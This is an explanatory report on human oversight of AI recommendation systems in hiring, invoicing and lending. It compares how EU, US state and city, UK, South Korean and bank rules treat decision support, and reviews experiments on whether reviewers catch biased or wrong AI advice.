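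The second recommendation is more demanding because it involves assessing oversight as well as describing it. The wholesaler would need some evidence that clerks notice wrong suggestions. NIST does not set a pass mark. The international and European draft standards on human oversight are more specialised sources for designing the procedure.

Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to AI systems that are not high-risk. A single provider, a deployer or a trade association can write a code, with or without help from civil society. Codes may also cover matters such as AI literacy, accessibility and environmental impact, for which the article calls for clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.

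An association of accounting-software vendors could, for example, adopt this code:

> At least once a year, members measure and publish the share of flagged invoices that turn out to be valid. Their products record every suggestion and decision. A clerk can release an invoice in one step. Members give customers at least 30 days' notice of any update that may change which invoices the product flags.

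These rules are based partly on Articles 12 to 14, but no authority could fine a member under the AI Act for breaking them. Customers can give them more force by including the code in the purchase contract. A vendor that claims in its advertising to follow the code but ignores it might also breach the rules on misleading advertising.

For the accounts module, such a code could be more useful than a certificate, even though it looks less official, because it commits the vendor to publishing a specific error rate, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

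### How much is a certificate worth?

Supporters of certification can point to the work an organisation has to do to get it. Before the audit, the wholesaler may not have known who could change the module's settings, whether anyone kept the logs or where suppliers should complain. It now has a named person responsible for each of these, and the auditors will return within a year. Internal policies often lapse when the manager who wrote them leaves, but a certified company has a reason to maintain them, because it could otherwise lose its certificate and perhaps a customer who requires one.

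CEN-CENELEC makes bigger claims for EN 18286, writing that "this standard changes everything". *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), its notice about the work of ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write the standard, describes the benefit for consumers as "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It is reasonable to expect fewer faults from a vendor that tests systematically and follows up complaints, but these claims are predictions, made before the high-risk duties apply to anyone.

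Critics can reply that a company may follow its procedures perfectly while its AI system still gives bad recommendations. Suppose that only 50 of the 500 invoices the module flags each month have a problem. The suppliers who sent the other 450 wait for their money without good reason. If the wholesaler's target is for a clerk to decide on every hold within two working days, and the clerks meet it, the auditor has no nonconformity to report. A competitor whose module flags 100 invoices to find the same 50 problems would receive the same certificate.

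The ISO/IEC standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. A clerk's review is a control in this sense. The auditor can confirm that the review takes place, but it may catch very few mistakes.

Certification bodies also have a conflict of interest, because the organisations they audit choose and pay them. Accreditation and impartiality rules reduce this problem, but an auditor known for being strict may still lose business to a more lenient one.

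The critics are right about what a certificate proves, but part of the problem lies in the targets that organisations choose. ISO/IEC 42001 requires objectives that are measurable where practicable, so the wholesaler could set one for accuracy, such as that at least half of all held invoices have a real problem. The auditor would then expect to see monthly figures, and some action if the share was only 10%. The certificate would still not guarantee good recommendations, but the wholesaler could not ignore bad ones without breaking its own rules.

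A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company will notice and correct the kinds of problems it has decided to look for. A customer can find out what those are by asking for the scope, the statement of applicability, the objectives and the latest results. If the company refuses to show any of these, the customer has to rely on the certificate alone for that information.

The vendor's certificate also does not cover the customer's operations. If the wholesaler has two clerks for 500 holds a month and the vendor tested the module with ten clerks, the vendor's procedures are of little help. Before buying, the wholesaler could run the module on 5,000 old invoices whose outcomes it already knows and count the false alarms and missed frauds. This test might take a few days and would show more about the module's recommendations than either company's certificate.

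## How do laws outside the EU treat systems that only recommend?

California's privacy regulations and UK data-protection law exempt software from their main duties if a person properly reviews its recommendations, but Colorado's AI law applies whenever a recommendation affects the outcome. Whether New York City's law on hiring tools applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the recommendation.

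An employer could therefore use the recruitment module the same way in Los Angeles and Denver but have duties to applicants only in Denver.

### California: has a person analysed the output?

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s] human decisionmaking". This means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

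- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- "review and analyze" the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter meets this test if they understand what a score of 69 means, read the CV and can invite the applicant without asking a manager. A recruiter who works only from the ranking fails it, because they have ignored the CV, which is obviously relevant. The regulations set no minimum reading time and do not require reviewers ever to disagree with the software. An employer could therefore claim human involvement even if its recruiters had followed the score 400 times in a row, though it would need good evidence that they had done any analysis.

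The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, meaning that people used its output as "a key factor". A score that recruiters weighed heavily would have met that definition even if they read every CV. The final regulations dropped the definition, so they cover less decision support than the draft did.

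The rules can still apply to the recruitment module if nobody reads low-scoring applications, because the employer then rejects those applicants without human involvement. The employer must give notice no later than when it collects the personal information. It cannot know then who will score below 70, so in practice it has to notify every applicant.

The notice must explain the specific purpose, how the technology works and how the business uses its output. If a person takes part in a way that doesn't count as human involvement, the notice must describe that person's role. People can also ask afterwards how the technology processed their information and how the output affected the decision. The business may leave trade secrets out of both the notice and the answer.

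People can generally opt out of the technology, but a business does not have to offer an opt-out if they can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer also does not have to offer one in hiring if it uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to do the job, and the technology works for the employer's purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. The regulations do not define "work", so an employer relying on this exception would want error rates like those in the sample instructions. The higher error rate for applicants with career breaks could be a problem if most of them are women.

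The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on notice, opting out and access. They must also assess the privacy risks of using the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring and lending. If that use began before the regulations took effect and continued afterwards, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027.

California's separate employment-discrimination rules have a much broader definition. They cover a computational process that makes a decision "or facilitates human decision making" about employment, according to the law firm Ogletree. A recruiter's careful review does not exempt the module. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes the rules as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies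 to AI.

Another bill, SB 947, concerns people who already have a job. The state legislature passed it in August 2026, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). It would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers, and require human oversight and verification when such systems assist in these decisions. Employers should check whether the governor signed it.

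### Colorado: did the output affect the outcome?

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The act covered "high-risk" systems and was due to take effect in February 2026, later postponed to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit against the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while the new legislation was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

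The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as one about employment, lending, insurance or housing. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The act lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways an output can affect the outcome.

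The recruitment module does all three. Unlike California, Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. The law firm ZwillGen still sees a possible argument for businesses whose reviewers examine every output alongside the underlying information and apply independent judgement, because the output may then not have affected the outcome. The workflow in which recruiters record a view before seeing the score would help to prove this, but only for applicants whose result stayed the same. The employer must give notice before it uses the module, so it cannot yet know who those applicants are.

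Human review before a decision can take a California employer outside the rules, while Colorado lets a rejected applicant request "meaningful human review" afterwards. The Colorado reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the CV, and must "not default to the system output".

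That last requirement is stricter than the EU AI Act's provisions on automation bias. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, whereas a Colorado reviewer who knows about it and still defaults to the score has not carried out a meaningful review. Defaulting to the score would be hard to prove in a single case, but a reviewer who had upheld all 200 rejections that applicants challenged would have to explain that record.

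The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 30 of the 295 applicants below the threshold asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the recruiter would need five hours. An employer could hardly call that unreasonable, but might if 3,000 applicants asked. The act also does not require the employer to keep the job open, so the review may come too late to help.

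After a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the module's role in plain language, and to explain how to request more information, correct personal data and obtain a review. The vendor must tell the employer about intended uses, known limitations, training data, human review and any updates that are likely to affect the results. Both must keep records for at least three years.

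Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and businesses will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. Rejected applicants can still sue under discrimination law, and the act divides liability between vendor and employer according to each one's fault. It also voids contract terms that make one party liable for the other's discrimination, with an exception for vendors whose customers used the product in ways the vendor had not intended.

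The attorney general must adopt rules on rejection notices and human review by 1 January 2027, and may also clarify "materially influence". Until then, employers that score applicants should assume the act covers them.

### New York City: does the score outweigh everything else?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

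Suppose an employer gives the module's score 40% of the weight, the recruiter's reading of the CV 35% and a work sample 25%. The law applies because the score counts most. If the employer changes the first two weights to 37% and 38%, the law no longer applies, though few applicants would notice a difference. Recruiters rarely use exact weights, so an employer can often describe the same practice as either covered by the law or outside it.

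An employer whose tool is covered must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" would be 0.8, the level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or career breaks.

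For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that concludes its tool is out of scope does not have to publish anything. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

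Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that good, but an employer with a poor result also had a reason to decide that its tool merely informed recruiters, and so publish nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the tools in use.

Official enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) re-examined 32 companies that the city had checked. It found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the city had found one.

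The AI Act also relies on self-classification, but New York employers do not have to record a decision that their tool is out of scope, so an inspector there has much less information to start with.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor answer that employers decide?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through an applicant-screening platform made by the business-software company Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts from the court documents that every application failed, "often within minutes" and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened it. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

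The main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if unintentionally. Workday denies responsibility, saying it supplies software and its customers do the hiring. It also argued that US employment-discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was not the applicants' employer, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

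In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But the court accepted his theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers, since the main federal law on employment discrimination defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

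The reasoning depends on what employers delegate, so it would not apply to every software company. An employer that lets a model decide who looks suitable has delegated part of the selection, even if a recruiter later chooses among the remaining applicants. Filtering a spreadsheet for applicants with a degree delegates nothing, because the employer has chosen the criterion itself.

The court also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If vendors were never responsible, an applicant might have to sue a hundred employers one by one, even though none of them knew how the screening worked. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported the agency theory in a brief.

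Workday can fairly object that its customers choose the settings and that some of them may read every application. The court accepted Mobley's allegations only to decide whether the case could continue. Neither the court nor a jury has found that the software discriminated or that employers delegated their decisions.

On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. According to HR Dive, Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts outside California had ruled that way.

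The claim survived, and *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) concluded that the court's order of 6 March 2026 had changed very little, although several commentators had made much of it. Mobley and the other plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint on 27 March. Workday again asked the court to dismiss parts of it, arguing in part that the claims were not sufficiently connected to California. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court granted some of this request but refused most of it. That appears to be the ruling that *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) described on 2 July.

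Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* (2026) reports that the court has also approved a notice to potential members of the collective and ordered Workday to produce its customer list. Applicants could use the list to identify employers they could also sue. Nothing in the court's reasoning protects an employer that delegated its screening to an agent.

The recruitment module vendor's risk depends partly on how customers use the software. The agency argument is strongest where the software rejects applicants without anyone considering them, and weaker where recruiters read every CV and often depart from the score. A vendor therefore has a financial interest in its customers' human oversight, which it may not have had before.

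### The UK and South Korea

The UK used to have the same rule on automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act uses the same words in its parallel rule for law enforcement, reproduced in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) on the UK's official legislation site.

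The UK has changed the consequences of that test more than the test itself. Unlike EU law, UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, but the organisation must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, which job applicants may well mention in a CV.

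If nobody read an application with a score of 61, an employer in Germany would probably have broken the law, but an employer in Britain could have acted lawfully, provided it offered the safeguards and had a valid legal basis for using the data.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that the guidance interprets "decision" broadly, so a sift that ends someone's application could count as well as the final job offer. The EU court's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores does not bind UK courts, but the ICO's approach might lead to a similar result for applicants who fall below a sift's threshold.

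According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the decision takes effect and the person has the authority to change the outcome. As in the EU, a review does not count if the software has already sent the rejection.

The ICO also gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight (A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making* (2026)). Such an employer may believe it is using decision support when it is legally making automated decisions, and so may never have set up the safeguards. The sample is small, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is across the country.

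South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, which includes systems for recruitment and loan screening. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that this involves defining when and how people can intervene, providing ways to interrupt the system and reverse its effects, and training staff in its limits. Companies must also name a responsible manager. These duties resemble Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but according to the law firm Shin & Kim, they fall on companies that develop AI or provide products and services using it. An employer that only uses the recruitment module for its own vacancies might not count as providing anything, in which case the duty would rest mainly with the vendor.

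### How should US banks treat models that inform decisions?

US bank supervisors treat a model as a source of risk whenever a bank bases decisions on its output, even if an employee makes each decision. Their main text was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which may result from "decisions made based on model output". A mortgage model can therefore be risky even if a loan officer signs every approval. An accurate model can also be risky if the bank misuses it, for example by applying a score designed for credit cards to small-business loans.

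The main human safeguard is "effective challenge", a critical analysis of the model by objective experts. They need to be independent and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Their work is closer to an overseer's than a reviewer's.

Banks can use outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what happened, to check whether the model is still accurate. If the model estimated that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The comparison leaves out people the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Similarly, an employer never learns how the applicants it did not hire would have performed.

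The principles also apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code and methods secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor whether it remains accurate.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore gives little help to a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications, although the agencies still expect the bank to have suitable controls.

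The bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. New guidance could follow. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework. Many will probably keep their existing validation teams for now.

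None of this is meant to protect borrowers. A model that wrongly refused credit to 500 good customers might cost the bank very little, and so count as a minor model risk. Borrowers have to rely on other laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a model made the decision.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could override state AI laws, but the proposals it was considering in September 2026 were still bills and drafts. President Trump has issued an executive order challenging state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state, for instance, but cannot itself repeal a state law.

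In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording might leave most state rules on decision support intact, because they concern how businesses use a system to decide about people. A vendor could still argue that Colorado's documentation duties target development.

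Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft reported in September that would also override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that month. A business preparing for 1 January 2027 would take a considerable risk if it stopped work on the California and Colorado rules in the hope that Congress would override them.

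### The recruitment module under each law

The table compares two ways of using the module. In one, recruiters read every CV, understand the score and sometimes depart from it. In the other, the employer rejects applicants who score below the threshold without anyone reading their applications. The table covers employers large enough for each law to apply and includes the rules that start in January 2027.

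| Law | Recruiters read every CV | Nobody reads low-scoring applications |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Rules on automated decisions do not apply | Notice and access to an explanation; an opt-out unless an exception applies |
| California employment-discrimination rules | Apply | Apply |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably applies: notice, explanation after rejection and human review on request | Applies, with the same duties |
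| New York City's Local Law 144 | Applies only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Applies: annual bias audit, published summary and notice |
| US federal discrimination law | Employer liable for unlawful discrimination; weaker case that the vendor is its agent | Employer liable for unlawful discrimination; stronger case that the vendor is its agent |
| UK GDPR | Rules on solely automated decisions probably do not apply | Probably allowed, with safeguards and stricter limits for sensitive data |
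| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably high-impact; supervision duties mainly for the vendor | Same |
| US bank guidance, if the employer is a bank | Of limited relevance and not enforceable; excludes modules built on generative AI | Same |

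## Do people catch wrong recommendations, and how can a business test it?

People catch some wrong recommendations, miss many others and overturn some correct ones. The results differ so much between tasks that a business cannot rely on a catch rate from someone else's experiment and has to test its own reviewers on the kinds of cases they handle.

Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments with artificial tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

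### Two experiments on hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the recruitment module. In it, 528 people in the United States screened CVs with biased AI advice. The researchers recruited them from an online panel rather than from personnel departments.

In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth CV was written for a different job, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants first worked without AI. In the next three rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in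 real language models, though some participants saw it reversed.

The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants picked more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
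| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias in only about one round in ten. For low-status jobs, they followed the severe bias about 85% of the time. Distrusting the advice offered little protection. Among participants who rated it as poor, advice severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance of a mostly White selection by about 45 percentage points.

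The four real candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants could follow the software without choosing a weaker one. Each participant also saw severe bias only once, and nobody could have spotted the pattern from one vacancy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether recruiters notice an unsuitable person at the top of a list, but strong evidence that reviewing vacancies one at a time does not filter out a bias that only becomes visible across many of them. An analyst who compares scores between groups is much more likely to find such a bias.

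For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed arithmetic test and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

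About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. But they did not follow either system much. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the software's recommendations.

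The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode fair advice partly to suit their own preferences. In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

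The tasks probably explain much of the difference between 90% and 55%. When candidates are equally qualified, a recommendation works as a tie-breaker. In the European experiment, the applicants visibly differed and the screen showed how the system had graded each characteristic, which gave participants plenty to disagree with. People did not reliably correct a discriminatory system in either experiment.

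### How often do people follow one particular mistake?

Neither hiring experiment reports how often people corrected an individual wrong recommendation. Clinical researchers have measured this directly, though reading a scan is not much like reading a CV. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms and attached a wrong AI suggestion to 12 of the mammograms. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

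Other experiments found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both samples rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

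Some of the variation comes from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by working fast, so they have little reason to check the recommendations. All four that found no bias used experts working in their own field. That is encouraging for employers with experienced recruiters, but the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

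### When does review make decisions worse?

Reviewers sometimes reject good advice, and this matters as well as how many errors they catch. Suppose a company's software recommends paying or holding each of 1,000 invoices, and 80 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 32 errors and leaves 48. They also wrongly overturn 5% of the 920 right ones, which adds 46. The company ends up with 94 errors, compared with 80 if reviewers had accepted every recommendation.

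None of the reviewers would notice this from their own work, because they would remember the 32 mistakes they caught and might never learn about the 46 they made.

The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct (the catch rate), and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn (the false-override rate). Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*). Review reduces errors only if the second figure is smaller, which means:

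*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046, so review does harm. To break even, reviewers would need to catch 0.046 ÷ 0.08 = 57.5% of the errors, or keep catching 40% and reduce their false override rate from 5% to just under 3.5%.

The table shows the break-even catch rate for other values. The 12.25% row uses the recruitment module's error rate from the sample instructions, where it misclassified 490 of 4,000 applicants.

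| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Reviewers overturn 2% of right ones | Reviewers overturn 5% | Reviewers overturn 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 8% | 23% | 57.5% | Impossible |
| 12.25% | 14% | 36% | 72% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 40% |

"Impossible" means that review adds errors even if reviewers catch every mistake. With a false-override rate of 5%, this happens once the software is wrong less than about 4.8% of the time. If a vendor cuts the software's error rate from 8% to 4%, a useful review could therefore become harmful unless reviewers also override recommendations less often.

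*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI, which found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not.

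The formula weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally serious. If paying a forged invoice costs a company ten times as much as delaying a valid one, the company should give the forged payment ten times the weight. Suppose that each correction in the example saves twice as much as a false override costs. The reviewers' 32 corrections then save 64 units, while their false overrides cost 46, so the review reduces total losses even though it increases the number of errors.

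The result also depends on which recommendations people review. Reviewing holds clearly makes sense for the wholesaler described earlier, because 450 of the 500 holds suggested each month were unnecessary. If clerks released 40% of the unnecessary holds, 180 suppliers would get their money on time, and the clerks would wrongly release only two or three of the 50 invoices with a real problem.

A company can use the same logic to decide which recommendations its reviewers check. Suppose that 50 of the 80 errors are among the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers check only those 200, at the same rates as before, they correct 20 errors and add 7 or 8, which leaves about 68 instead of 94. This is an easy choice for invoices but a riskier one for job applicants, because data-protection law may treat a rejection that nobody reviewed as a solely automated decision.

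### Green's case against oversight rules

If human review can add errors, a rule that relies on it may not protect anyone. Green (2021) develops this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, drawing on 41 policy documents, 23 of which are laws or bills. The paper focuses on public bodies, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

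The documents provide for human oversight in three ways. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the system's output. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer has authority, understands the system and considers all the relevant information.

Green argues that the research supports none of these. A restriction on solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add somebody who approves everything. Giving people discretion to override recommendations often makes outcomes worse. For example, US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to help people understand the system can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

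Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because software that nobody would trust on its own becomes acceptable once a person nominally checks it. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Oversight rules also let the people who bought the software blame the reviewer when it fails, while they still take the credit when it works. In Detroit, police arrested a man after an obviously wrong facial-recognition match. The vendors blamed the human operators. The police chief, who said the system was wrong 96% of the time, insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

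In a business, a vendor might advertise that its hiring module chooses candidates better than recruiters do, while its terms of service make the recruiter responsible for every choice. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer could then discipline a recruiter who had thirty seconds to review each CV.

The experiments support Green's argument only in part. The Washington results are good evidence that reviewers pass bias on. The European experiments show that professionals may also override fair advice to suit their own preferences, as Green would expect. At the US Military Academy, people rarely followed wrong advice, but they often rejected good advice, which fits the claim that overrides often do harm. None of these experiments tested whether oversight rules shift blame or encourage organisations to buy worse systems. The evidence for that part of the argument comes from cases such as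 Detroit, which show that it can happen but not how often.

Green would keep people involved in decisions but require agencies to justify in a written report why they want to use an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. Agencies could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

### Can design, authority and testing make oversight work?

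Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but argue that failure depends on conditions an organisation can change. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Besides the authority, knowledge and motivation discussed earlier, overseers need a feasible way to intervene in the time available. Productivity targets that reward fast acceptance undermine these conditions. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so signed approvals alone do not show that it is effective.

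There is evidence that circumstances affect how often people catch AI mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is a reason to make disagreeing as quick as agreeing, as in the sample screen for the recruitment module. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

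Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation is one of the better-supported design measures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that it reduces over-reliance. Green calls it promising but doubts that design can solve the whole problem.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Ease of checking is central to the disagreement, because Green thinks that judging a prediction is usually harder than making one. Both can be right about different parts of the same screen, since a recruiter can quickly check whether a CV mentions an accounting certificate, but not whether the applicant will perform badly.

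The evidence that training and warnings help is weaker. Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. In the Washington experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. Stereotypes then seemed to influence their choices less, with shifts of about 13% for some groups, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The European professionals knew that their system could discriminate, yet they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and this result suggests that awareness may not be enough.

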